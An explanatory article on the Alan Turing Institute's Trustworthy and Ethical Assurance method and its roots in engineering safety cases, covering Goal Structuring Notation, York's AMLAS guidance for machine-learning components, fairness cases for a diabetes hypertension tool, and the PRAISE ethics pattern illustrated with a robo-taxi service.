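# Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance at the Alan Turing Institute and its roots in safety cases

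## What is a safety case, and how did York adapt it to machine learning?

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method, supported by an open-source software platform, for arguing that a technology is fair, explainable or otherwise ethically sound. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed it with the University of York. A TEA user states an ethical claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to them. Engineers have long used the same method to argue that reactors, aircraft and oil platforms are safe, in documents called safety cases. TEA uses the form of a safety case with some changes to the notation, so knowing how safety cases work and how they can fail helps a reader judge TEA.

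### Why regulators asked for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It is one kind of assurance case, the general term for such an argument about any property. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gives the security case as another kind.

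The older way to assure safety was to follow rules. Investigators studied an accident, somebody wrote down the practice that would have prevented it, and firms documented that they complied. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that this works well for things like building codes but poorly for novel designs, because rules drawn from past accidents don't address new kinds of accident. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the choice of methods to the firm. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very close to a safety case.

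The offshore oil and gas industry kept the older approach. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, endorsed the Robens approach and recommended goal-based safety cases for the industry. These were meant to end box-ticking and make operators take responsibility for understanding their own hazards. Rushby writes that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. The fall is encouraging, but the disaster had given the whole industry reason to change, so this before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of safety cases.

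Early safety cases were written as narratives, and their reasoning was hard to follow. In 1995 three York researchers, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument, which was often convincing. Researchers at York addressed this by drawing the argument as a diagram.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s, has six main elements. A rectangle holds a *goal*, a claim written as a sentence that could be true or false. A parallelogram holds a *strategy*, a short description of how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. A circle holds a *solution*, a reference to an item of evidence. A rounded box holds *context*, a definition or a pointer to a document that fixes what a claim covers. An oval marked A holds an *assumption*, a statement the writer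 deliberately leaves unsupported, and an oval marked J holds a *justification*, the writer's reason for choosing a strategy or wording a claim a certain way.

Two kinds of arrow join them. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a goal down to its strategies, sub-goals or evidence. An arrow with a hollow head means "in context of" and runs sideways to contexts, assumptions and justifications. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where they attach, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

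Strategies confuse newcomers, because they add nothing to the claims. Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) compares them to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working:

$$3xy^3 + 2x^2y^2 + 5xy = 17y \quad \text{(divide both sides by } y\text{)}$$

$$3xy^2 + 2x^2y + 5x = 17$$

The comparison also shows, perhaps unintentionally, why assumptions should be stated. Dividing by $y$ is valid only if $y$ is not zero, and the example omits this condition. In a GSN diagram, it would belong in an assumption beside the strategy, where a reviewer could see it and object.

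Tim Kelly, one of the three York researchers, gave a six-step method for building such a diagram from the top down:

1. Identify the goal to support.
2. Define the basis on which the goal is stated, meaning its context.
3. Identify a strategy for supporting it.
4. Define the basis of the strategy, including its assumptions and justifications.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, and return to step 1 for each of them.
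6. Where a goal is concrete enough, stop and cite the evidence.

A small argument about an unnamed control system, which Origin Consulting (York) prints in full, shows how the steps work. The top goal is that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Its context is a definition of the system and a description of its operating role. Neither defines "acceptably safe", which the standard allows because the argument below the goal must explain what safety means for this system.

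Two sub-goals support the top one. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every hazard they identified. The strategy is to address each hazard in turn, using a list from an earlier hazard analysis and assuming that the list is complete. The three resulting goals are that hazard H1 no longer exists, that H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and that H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. These goals are specific enough to support directly with evidence. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour, supports the claim about H1. A fault tree analysis, which calculates the probability of a failure from the faults that could combine to cause it, supports the other two.

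The remaining sub-goal is that the software has a safety integrity level (SIL, a grade of rigour from 1 to 4) appropriate to the hazards. The argument splits by subsystem, with SIL 4 for the primary protection system and SIL 2 for the secondary one, and cites records of the development process for each. A reviewer could reasonably ask why those levels are right, because the diagram contains only an assertion that the allocation is correct and complete. The standard suggests that the developers might have to justify it. This gap would be much easier to miss in a prose report.

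The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends drawing the diagram early, while many of its boxes still hold assumptions. Testing and analysis replace the assumptions with evidence as the design matures, and the diagram also serves as a list of work still to do.

### Warrants, and why the argument stays open

An engineer can use a fault tree to calculate how often H2 will occur, but the result is reliable only if the tree includes every way H2 can occur and the failure rates fed into it are right. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work on argument in the 1950s heavily influenced the early development of GSN, used the term *warrant* for the reason that entitles someone to move from evidence to a claim.

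In GSN, a strategy can explain how sub-goals support a goal, but the rules don't allow a strategy between a goal and its evidence, where the warrant often matters most. The writer can put that warrant in a justification or leave it out. Version 3 of the standard partly fixes this with the assurance claim point, a mark on a link where the writer attaches a separate argument for confidence in that link.

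Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field was unfortunate. Classical logic separates an argument's form from its subject matter, so anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Toulmin gave up that separation because he cared about contested fields such as aesthetics and ethics, where people may not share premises. Rushby's objection is persuasive for certifying flight software but much less so for arguing that a system is fair, because disagreement over premises is usually the hard part of that argument.

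A safety case is *defeasible* even when every warrant is written out. It gives good reason for its conclusion, but new information can overturn it. If a technician discovers a fourth hazard in the control system, the proof about H1 is still valid and the fault tree for H2 and H3 is still correct, but the argument no longer supports the top goal because it assumed the list of hazards was complete. Nobody can rule this out in advance, because testers can't run every path through software of even moderate size and knowledge of the environment is always incomplete. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted method for measuring how strong such an argument is, so evaluation depends largely on judgement.

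A neat diagram can obscure all this. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that using GSN does not prove an argument true, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that it can give an "unrealistic impression of rigour" when applied badly. Reviewers find it easier to check the boxes in a diagram than to notice that one is missing.

Two extensions help with scale. An *argument pattern* is a reusable template with blanks in curly brackets, as in "{Hazard H} has been sufficiently mitigated", and symbols for optional or repeated parts. The writer must fill or remove every blank before delivery. Patterns spread good practice, but they also make it easy to reuse an argument where it does not belong. *Modules* divide a large case among several teams. One team can use an element called an away goal to cite a claim that another team supports elsewhere. This works only if both teams understand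 the claim in the same way.

### AMLAS: a safety case for a learned component

Conventional software starts from a detailed specification, and developers can argue in its safety case that the code meets it. With machine learning (ML), developers supply examples in place of much of that specification, and training produces the behaviour. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out York's method for building a safety case for an ML component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the newer journal version and has the same six stages. Each stage runs alongside development and ends when the team fills in a GSN pattern. Together, the six completed patterns make up the component's safety case.

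| Stage | What the developers must argue | Main evidence and records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the system safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of system, environment and component; the allocated requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | The ML requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | Results of expert review or simulation |
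| 3. Data management | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Justification of the data requirements; log of how the team generated the data; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each ML requirement on inputs absent from development | Test results, formal proofs, or both; justification of the verification data |
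| 6. Deployment | The system safety requirements still hold once the component runs in the real system | Log of deployment assumptions; platform validation report; integration tests |

The journal version uses a camera-based detector of stop signs in a self-driving car as its example. Scoping starts with questions about the vehicle, such as how many stop signs it may miss per thousand miles, perhaps compared with a careful and competent human driver, and how far away it must see a sign to brake comfortably. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements from questions like these. The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1 per cent in each frame. The detector must also place each sign it detects within 1.2 metres of its true position.

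These figures make sense only for this vehicle. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 18 false detections a minute, so the requirement depends on a separate decision component that combines many frames before it brakes. Errors also cluster, so if the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, a detector could reach it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, perhaps because that sign is muddy. This stage explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements, and AMLAS leaves the support for that assumption to the safety case for the complete vehicle.

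Stage 2 turns the requirements into something developers can measure on a model. For the stop-sign detector this is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are genuine, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. AMLAS always demands a robustness requirement as well, and here the same score must hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. (The 2021 guidance used a pedestrian detector, with different numbers: position within 5 pixels, and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people.)

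This translation seems to me the weakest step in the example. A single score combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced signs, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold rarely captures safe performance. They require the developers to justify the 0.90 threshold by showing that the three original requirements are satisfied, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

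The data must then satisfy four criteria: relevance to the place of use, accuracy of the labels, balance between classes, and completeness across the conditions in the robustness requirement. Those conditions alone give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes images of irrelevant signs. It trains the staff who draw the boxes and checks a random sample of their work. Images of heavy rain are scarce, so the team adds synthetic ones. Using them requires arguing for a new claim, that simulated rain is close enough to real rain.

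During model learning, the team records each choice and the reason for it. It picks YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck because it considers the driving scenes similar. Training produces several candidates that pass the internal tests. The team looks for one where it could not reduce missed signs without increasing false alarms, then decides which trade-off between the two is safer for the vehicle.

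AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development. The verifiers hide their data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the specific failures in it without fixing the general weakness. They also choose data likely to make the model fail, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. In an illustrative analysis, the detector's score drops below 0.90 once fog exceeds 0.5 on a scale the verifiers define, so the robustness claim holds if fog in normal operation stays below that level. This reasoning works only if the scale relates to real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues observe that proving that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 is of little use in predicting how it will behave in rain. According to Paterson and colleagues, such formal methods also cannot yet handle networks as large as many used in industry.

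Deployment can invalidate the findings of earlier stages. The car's computer needs a lightweight software library that stores the network's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification on that hardware. Once the system is in service, the team continues to monitor the model's performance and whether the original requirements still fit. This monitoring is needed because use can reveal hazards that the design-stage analysis missed, as happened with a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. After deployment, its users found that it had correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the tissue. This new information defeated part of the safety case, so the team returned to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

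Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system, and it has supported guidance in British defence, the National Health Service and the car industry. Paterson and colleagues fairly describe the published studies as "some evidence of applicability". The studies show that people can complete the method and find it useful for connecting hazards to requirements, but they don't show that the resulting systems cause fewer accidents.

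AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. The journal version does not cover large language models. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, fits the method awkwardly. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, and had most difficulty defining the scope and safety requirements in such an uncertain clinical setting. But Paterson and colleagues leave a proper adaptation to reinforcement learning for future work.

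More importantly for TEA, AMLAS covers ethical concerns only where they affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues accept that interpretability may be crucial to whether people accept a system, but they count it as a safety requirement only when the developers link it clearly to a safety outcome. They apply the same test to security and usability. An eye-disease model that shows clinicians a map of the retina can pass if the map helps them catch a wrong diagnosis. Balance between groups can also qualify. They criticise a model for predicting acute kidney failure because 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men, so it may perform far worse for under-represented patients. AMLAS would not address a model that worked equally well for everyone but gave patients no explanation they could understand, or a system that distributed some benefit unfairly without endangering anybody. Christopher Burr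 and David Leslie set out to remove that limit with ethical assurance, also in 2021, by allowing the main goal of a case to be an ethical one, whether or not it affects safety.

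## What does TEA take from safety cases, and what does it change?

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) begin their case for ethical goals with the example of a power station that runs safely and reliably while its pollution harms the environment. A sound safety case may therefore leave out a serious ethical question. They concede in a footnote that a broad enough definition of safety would cover pollution, but reply that in practice "safety" tends to mean whatever an industry's technical and legal standards cover. The argument is stronger for medical AI, because a patient's right to understand and refuse a treatment is harder to treat as a matter of safety. They accordingly object to AMLAS's rule on interpretability, which is based only on safety.

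### Reflect, act, justify

Burr and Leslie define ethical assurance as "using structured argumentation to provide reviewable assurance" that the evidence supports certain normative claims, meaning claims about how a system ought to be. They include "reviewable" because they want people outside the team to question the argument.

A team builds the case through a repeating cycle of reflection, action and justification. Burr and Leslie's example is an imaginary hospital tool that predicts which incoming patients are likely to deteriorate. In reflection, the team chooses its ethical goals and asks what could threaten them at each stage of the project. For instance, if many local patients work in poor conditions, the team might ask whether the data capture the resulting risk to their health. In action, the team might collect better data, then choose a fairness constraint for training and test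 whether it worked. In justification, it gathers records of what it did and connects them to claims. The cycle runs through design, development and deployment, from the first planning meeting to the decision to update or withdraw the model. The team can also end the project during reflection if it decides that the likely harms outweigh the benefits.

Much of TEA is ordinary safety-case practice: a top goal, smaller claims, evidence, reusable patterns and an argument that grows with the design. Burr and Leslie add a link from the end of the project back to its beginning, because a technology's social effects often appear only once it is in use and because people's ethical expectations change.

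One change is that TEA lets a team make claims about the project as well as the system. Safety cases do cite the development process, but mainly because a careful process makes dangerous faults less likely. Burr and Leslie think that the way a team works can also help make a project legitimate, so a case may include claims such as "we consulted a panel of experts". These project claims are easier to prove, and a team can offer them instead of showing results. In one of their examples, an early impact assessment justifies the claim that the team has achieved sustainability for the design phase. That seems too generous, because the assessment shows only that the team looked for harms, and the team might have found some.

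TEA also changes who writes the case. Burr and Leslie want affected people to help set the goals and judge the argument. They made the notation simpler than GSN so that people without engineering training could take part, and they accept that it can express less. They offer no test of whether people find the simpler diagrams easier to challenge.

### How simple is the notation now?

The notation has since moved back towards GSN. The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard*, a draft from April 2024, had five elements: goal claim, property claim, strategy, evidence and context. Context could attach only to the goal claim, and the standard had no element for assumptions or justifications. The current user guide, the TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide*, restores both. The TEA Platform's *Assurance Case Model*, which is written for developers, defines further element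 types for linking separate cases.

| GSN | Current TEA platform | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Goal claim | States an ethical or other normative goal; usually one per case |
| Lower goal | Property claim | Can concern the project as well as the system |
| Strategy | Strategy | Optional, as a guide to how the argument divides |
| Solution | Evidence | Can support several property claims, but nothing else |
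| Context, assumption, justification | The same three, as attributes | Attach to goal claims, property claims and strategies, never to evidence |
| Module, away goal, contract | The same three, in the data model | The user guide mentions only a "module extension" |
| Assurance claim point | No listed counterpart | No separate argument for confidence in a link |

The data model also lets a user record an objection inside the case by marking one element as a *defeater* of another. A reader can then see the objection next to the claim it challenges, without searching a comment thread.

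TEA has not restored the explicit warrant, which Burr and Leslie placed between evidence and claim in 2021 and called "absolutely crucial". In their example, a team adjusts a model so that its outputs no longer correlate with a protected characteristic such as sex. Test results can show that the adjustment worked, but not that removing the correlation is what fairness requires of this tool. Their warrant for that was that a representative group of stakeholders and experts had discussed the options and chosen this one.

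The closest equivalent in the current platform is a justification attached to the property claim. One of the guide's sample justifications, "Fairness metrics were selected based on stakeholder consultation workshops", serves almost the same purpose as the 2021 warrant. But if three pieces of evidence support the claim, a reader can't tell which of them the justification applies to. The team also can't attach the workshop records to the justification, because evidence can support only property claims. An author can work around this by turning the warrant into a property claim, such as "this measure of fairness is appropriate for this tool", and attaching the records to that, but the platform doesn't require it.

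### From "this tool is fair" to a claim someone can test

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies TEA to a tool that helps clinicians judge whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of developing hypertension, for example within the next six months. The tool's developers began with a primary care dataset of more than a million patient entries from Bradford, in northern England. They narrowed these to 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes and selected 42,000 for training and testing. They kept the 20 variables that clinics had recorded most often, such as body mass index and blood cell counts, then trained four kinds of model and combined their predictions.

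Burr and Leslie's template for a goal claim has blanks for the system, the context of use and the normative goal. "This tool is fair" is too vague, because the reader has to ask what fairness means here. For their hospital tool, they start with "The use of the decision support tool helps advance health equity", then add who uses it and where, and leave the definition of health equity to a linked element. In the revised claim, "helps advance" becomes "can help advance", which is much harder to refute because it could still be true of a tool that widened health inequalities everywhere it was tried.

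Kaas and colleagues specify the hypertension tool and its patients but leave "fair" to the lower claims. Their first examples are that the tool does not discriminate against patients and, more narrowly, that it does not discriminate against marginalised sub-groups. A reviewer still couldn't say what result would prove either claim false. The claim could develop like this, with the last two versions and the figure in them added for illustration:

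1. The tool is fair.
2. The tool for predicting hypertension in patients with type 2 diabetes is fair.
3. When clinicians use the tool in primary care, no group of patients bears a markedly larger share of its mistakes, and clinicians carry no unreasonable burden.
4. Among patients who develop hypertension within six months, the proportion whom the tool wrongly rated low-risk is no more than 2 percentage points higher in any listed age, sex or ethnic group than overall.

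The third version could serve as the goal claim and the fourth as one of its property claims. The fourth is capable of being wrong, as the user guide requires of property claims. It focuses on missed cases because those patients may lose the chance of early treatment, and the team would have to defend that choice against other definitions of fairness.

Kaas and colleagues want the case to include claims from every stage, not just error rates, and they want fairness to cover clinicians as well as patients. In design, the team should show that a suitably diverse group helped define the problem, perhaps with meeting records. In development, it should explain how it chose the variables and handled missing data. In deployment, it has to settle whether clinicians should treat the prediction like a second opinion from a junior colleague or from a senior one, and what happens to a clinician who overrules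 it and turns out to be wrong. If clinicians must also monitor the tool's performance, the team needs to show that they are able to and explain why the extra work is fair, for instance because they are excused from other duties.

The TEA Platform glossary gives three tests for evidence. *Relevance* is how directly the evidence supports the claim, *reliability* is how trustworthy its source is, and *sufficiency* is whether there is enough of it. Burr and Leslie had earlier drawn on the law of evidence, using relevance, materiality and admissibility. Applying the glossary's tests to what Kaas and colleagues report about the hypertension tool reveals several gaps.

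The developers measured the model by its accuracy, the percentage of patients it classified correctly, and by Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of predictions that match the actual outcome and $p_e$ is the proportion that would match by chance alone. Both metrics are relevant to the claim that the tool predicts well, but when calculated over all patients together they provide little evidence about whether it treats groups equally. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of patients, and the model is right for 60 per cent of that group and 90 per cent of everyone else. Overall accuracy is then 87 per cent. The paper gives no error rates for separate groups, so the evidence most relevant to the fourth version of the claim is missing. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that the developers used these two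 metrics because they were the defaults in a software package, and that the choice needs justifying.

Reliability depends partly on the records. The developers filled in missing values with the average from other patients. If people who seldom see a doctor have more gaps in their records, this makes them look more typical than they are, and even a group-by-group test could give a misleading error rate for them. The choice of variables raises a similar worry, because a factor that clinics rarely record is left out even if it matters a lot to a particular group. Berk Ozturk, the first author of the study that describes the model, also co-wrote *Fair by design*, so a test by independent researchers on patients from another region would be stronger evidence.

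The developers consulted a clinician several times to check that the chosen variables matched those that clinicians use to assess risk. These consultations are good evidence that the variables match, but they are not sufficient to show that a diverse team shaped the project, and they are not evidence of what patients think is fair. The 42,000 records are less than 9 per cent of the 476,000, so a reviewer would need to know how the selected patients differ from the rest to judge whether the records are sufficient.

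A reviewer should not accept the goal claim on this evidence, and Kaas and colleagues don't ask anyone to. They are showing how a team would construct the argument, and they call their map of fairness questions a proof of concept. A competent statistician would probably have asked for error rates by group without a diagram. TEA seems to add more by raising questions about clinicians' workload and responsibility, which a statistical audit could easily leave out.

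### What the platform offers, and who has used it

According to the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the software has a graphical case builder, a training curriculum and a community area where users can browse shared cases and patterns. The creator of a case controls who may view, comment on or edit it. Publishing a case creates a numbered snapshot, with comments switched on or off. Affected people can therefore help write a case only if its creator gives them access. Support for plugins, which would let users add their own components, is planned but not yet available.

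In *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, a case study on the UK government's website, TEA's developers suggest using it for internal quality checks, documentation, compliance and auditing. The documented projects are more exploratory. In a digital health project that ran from April to December 2023 with funding from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, the team held workshops and prepared two fairness cases, one for the hypertension tool and one for CemrgApp, software that processes images and other data about the heart. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) presents both cases as illustrations.

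The next project, from March to September 2024, concerned digital twins, which are computer models of particular physical things that their operators update with data from the originals. The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a project note, describes three draft argument patterns that the team wrote with about 45 researchers and developers of digital twins:

- explainable twins in health research and care
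- safe and fair twins in infrastructure
- accurate twins of the natural environment

Burr and Leslie had expected ethical patterns to carry the most authority when they emerged from many completed cases, and saw discussion among stakeholders as an alternative. These patterns came from discussion among people who build or study digital twins. The note mentions no patients or residents. When the team wrote it, they also planned to offer the finished patterns to every user as templates.

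CVD-Net, a research programme on digital twins of the cardiovascular system, has supported the platform since October 2024. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds CVD-Net through a grant held by Steven Niederer, who also co-wrote the digital health report. This support shows that a group of intended users values TEA enough to help pay for it, but not that CVD-Net's researchers have completed a case or changed a model because of one.

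### The Turing's change of mission

The Turing supports the platform's continuing development and maintenance, so the institute's priorities affect TEA's future. In October 2025 those priorities still included much of TEA's subject matter. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) reported a programme covering health and the environment as well as defence and national security.

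UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, then asked for something narrower. Its midterm review, covered in April by UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026), found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Under the main recommendations in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the Turing should have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It should also set priorities more openly, restore external scientific advice and agree with EPSRC, which is part of UKRI, on how to measure value for money. UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment.

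The institute's new head, George Williamson, has accepted the change of direction. In October, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported that he would make national resilience the main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting state-backed disinformation. On 30 November, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported a more favourable midterm review, which found "positive progress" on value for money.

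UKRI's announcement does not mention TEA, so any effect on the platform can only be inferred. A method for arguing that a system is safe, secure or explainable could be useful for critical infrastructure, and the infrastructure pattern would fit the new mission well. Fairness in healthcare and models of the natural environment seem more at risk, although the CVD-Net grant gives the cardiovascular work some separate funding. The code is open source, so York or anyone else could keep the software running if the Turing stopped, but they would have to find the money and staff.

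## How does York's pattern argue that a system is ethically acceptable?

York's researchers were also extending assurance cases towards ethics, beginning with a single property, interpretability. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for arguing that people can understand how a model works. Burr and Leslie report its top claim as "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}".

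The context includes the time, the setting and the audience. Ward explains in *Interpretability requirements* that developers generally need to understand the logic of the whole model so they can predict and correct its mistakes. End users, and investigators after an accident, need to know why it reached a particular decision. A model could therefore be interpretable enough for its developers but not for a patient.

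Ward and Habli tell a team to start by asking why the project needs interpretability. Their reason is safety. Burr and Leslie found this focus narrow, as they did in AMLAS, but accept that the pattern might also serve wider ethical goals. Even then, the finished case would support only a claim about interpretability. For example, a self-driving taxi could explain every decision clearly and still put local drivers out of work.

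In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues present a pattern for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable overall. They call it PRAISE, a loose acronym for "principles-based ethics assurance". They wanted a single argument because, with separate cases for fairness, privacy and safety, nobody is responsible for deciding what to do when those goals conflict.

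Porter and colleagues also distinguish top-down patterns from bottom-up ones. In a top-down pattern, the designers fix the structure and the smaller claims in advance, as Ward and Habli did. In a bottom-up pattern, people directly affected by a system help to design the argument. Porter and colleagues put Burr and Leslie's ethical assurance, the basis of TEA, in the bottom-up group. The Alan Turing Institute's patterns for digital mental health technology fit that description because they were co-designed. Its digital twin patterns fit less well because researchers and developers drafted them.

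York's researchers wrote PRAISE as a detailed template, but they want people affected by each system to help complete it and check the result, and they expect this to change the template at times. A PRAISE team has to address consent or visibly skip it, whereas a TEA team that chose fairness as its goal can build its case without mentioning consent. The drawback is that York's researchers chose the headings before anyone affected by a particular system had a say.

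### What "acceptable" means

The top goal of PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in the intended context. Porter and colleagues define the use of a system as acceptable if affected stakeholders "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

This test comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon was testing general principles of conduct, whereas PRAISE applies the idea to one decision about one system.

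The word "reasonably" matters because anyone can object to anything. A taxi firm might oppose self-driving taxis only because it wants to keep its fares high. Scanlon assumes that people have interests of their own but also want terms that others with the same attitude could accept. A driver who would lose work and get nothing in return has a much better objection than the firm. If the council only added up benefits, the convenience of thousands of passengers might outweigh that driver's loss, but Scanlon's test requires that someone be able to justify the loss to the driver.

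Porter and colleagues argue that nobody could reasonably reject a system whose benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably across the affected groups. An equitable distribution takes account of existing injustices and treats people fairly in light of them, so it need not be equal. I think the weak point in this inference is its reliance on groups, because Scanlon's objectors are individuals. A service could be fair to pedestrians on average and still be dangerous for blind pedestrians, so the result depends on how finely the team divides people up.

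### Benefits, risks and autonomy

The argument uses four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for human autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports all four. Each principle has its own GSN module. Justice sits directly under the top goal, but a team works through the other three first, because it needs to know what is being distributed before it can judge whether the distribution is just.

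Porter and colleagues illustrate the modules with an imaginary robo-taxi service. Its driverless cars take passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

In the *beneficence* module, the team lists who benefits and how in a table called a benefits matrix. It must justify what it says about each benefit's kind, likelihood and importance to the group, then monitor whether the benefit lasts. Passengers may get cheaper and more convenient travel, while pedestrians and residents may get safer streets and cleaner air. The team needs empirical evidence that these benefits are likely, and might consult each group about how much they matter. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". They also note that regulators have seldom turned the principle that AI should be beneficial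 into a requirement.

The *non-maleficence* module works in much the same way, with severity in place of importance. Its goal is that the system causes no *unjustified* harm, since even driving to the shops exposes other people to some risk. Besides collisions, the taxis might frighten pedestrians, film them without permission, or detect some of them less reliably because the training data did not represent the local population. The team tries to control the risks, then uses a residual risk matrix to record those that remain.

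The *human autonomy* module covers people close to the system, including taxi drivers and other road users. The team has to support five claims for them:

- The system does not unduly nudge or coerce them.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to features of the world that they would want it to respond to.
- They can give informed consent or opt out.
- They can physically intervene when something goes wrong.

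The third claim is the least familiar. A passenger travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, even if sharing the ride is efficient. If the car picked them up anyway, it would be acting on reasons the passenger does not share.

Consent is harder to get from pedestrians, who can't agree to terms before they cross the road. Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent on behalf of people who can't practically do so themselves. This greatly weakens the consent requirement, because a pedestrian who disagrees with the regulator still has to use the street.

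Giving people physical control also needs care. Pedestrians should be able to stop or avoid a faulty car, but suddenly asking a passenger to take over could make matters worse. The passenger could also become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Porter and colleagues suggest that the car might do better to stop safely before handing over control.

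The team records the remaining limits in a human autonomy matrix. Porter and colleagues don't complete the three matrices, but their examples suggest entries like these:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, stress, biased detection, filming | Can they stop or avoid a faulty car? |
| Residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Loss of privacy, environmental damage | Does the service unduly nudge their daily behaviour? |
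| Taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | Affected as road users, but with no specific example |

### How justice combines the three

The justice module uses the three matrices together, because a risk that seems tolerable on its own may seem unfair when compared with someone else's benefit. The module has three steps.

The team first removes what Hansson calls problematic role combinations. No group may bear only risk, no group that bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated, and nobody may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The taxi drivers' position breaks the first rule, because they risk losing work and get no benefit. The operator would have to give them some benefit or meaningful compensation. Pedestrians might need compensation too, if the streets become only slightly safer. Porter and colleagues adopt the working assumption that deploying the system would not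 be ethically acceptable if the team can't remove such a combination.

I think this is the most useful part of the pattern, because an outsider can easily spot an empty cell in a table. But its usefulness depends on who has a row. Porter and colleagues ask whether the argument should include the miners who extract the metals, the workers who label training images, and future generations. If miners got only danger from the project, it would fail the same test for them as it did for the taxi drivers, so a team could make its system look acceptable by leaving them out of the table.

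Next, the team checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole might benefit even though disabled passengers can't use the cars. Low-income residents might have to travel further to find affordable transport once the service arrives. Either finding could require changes to the vehicle, the service or the streets.

The last step is to reach agreement by *reflective equilibrium*, a procedure the philosopher John Rawls used to work out principles of justice. Porter and colleagues adapt it to decisions about a particular system. A multidisciplinary team meets the affected groups or their trusted representatives. Together they move back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles, and practical facts such as costs and laws, and propose changes. They stop when everyone can accept the distribution without further changes or unpalatable compromises.

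For the robo-taxi, the participants might agree on these conditions:

- The council publishes data on the air that residents breathe, and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold.
- The service area is adapted for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- Residents have further consultations about whether the service is unduly changing their daily behaviour.
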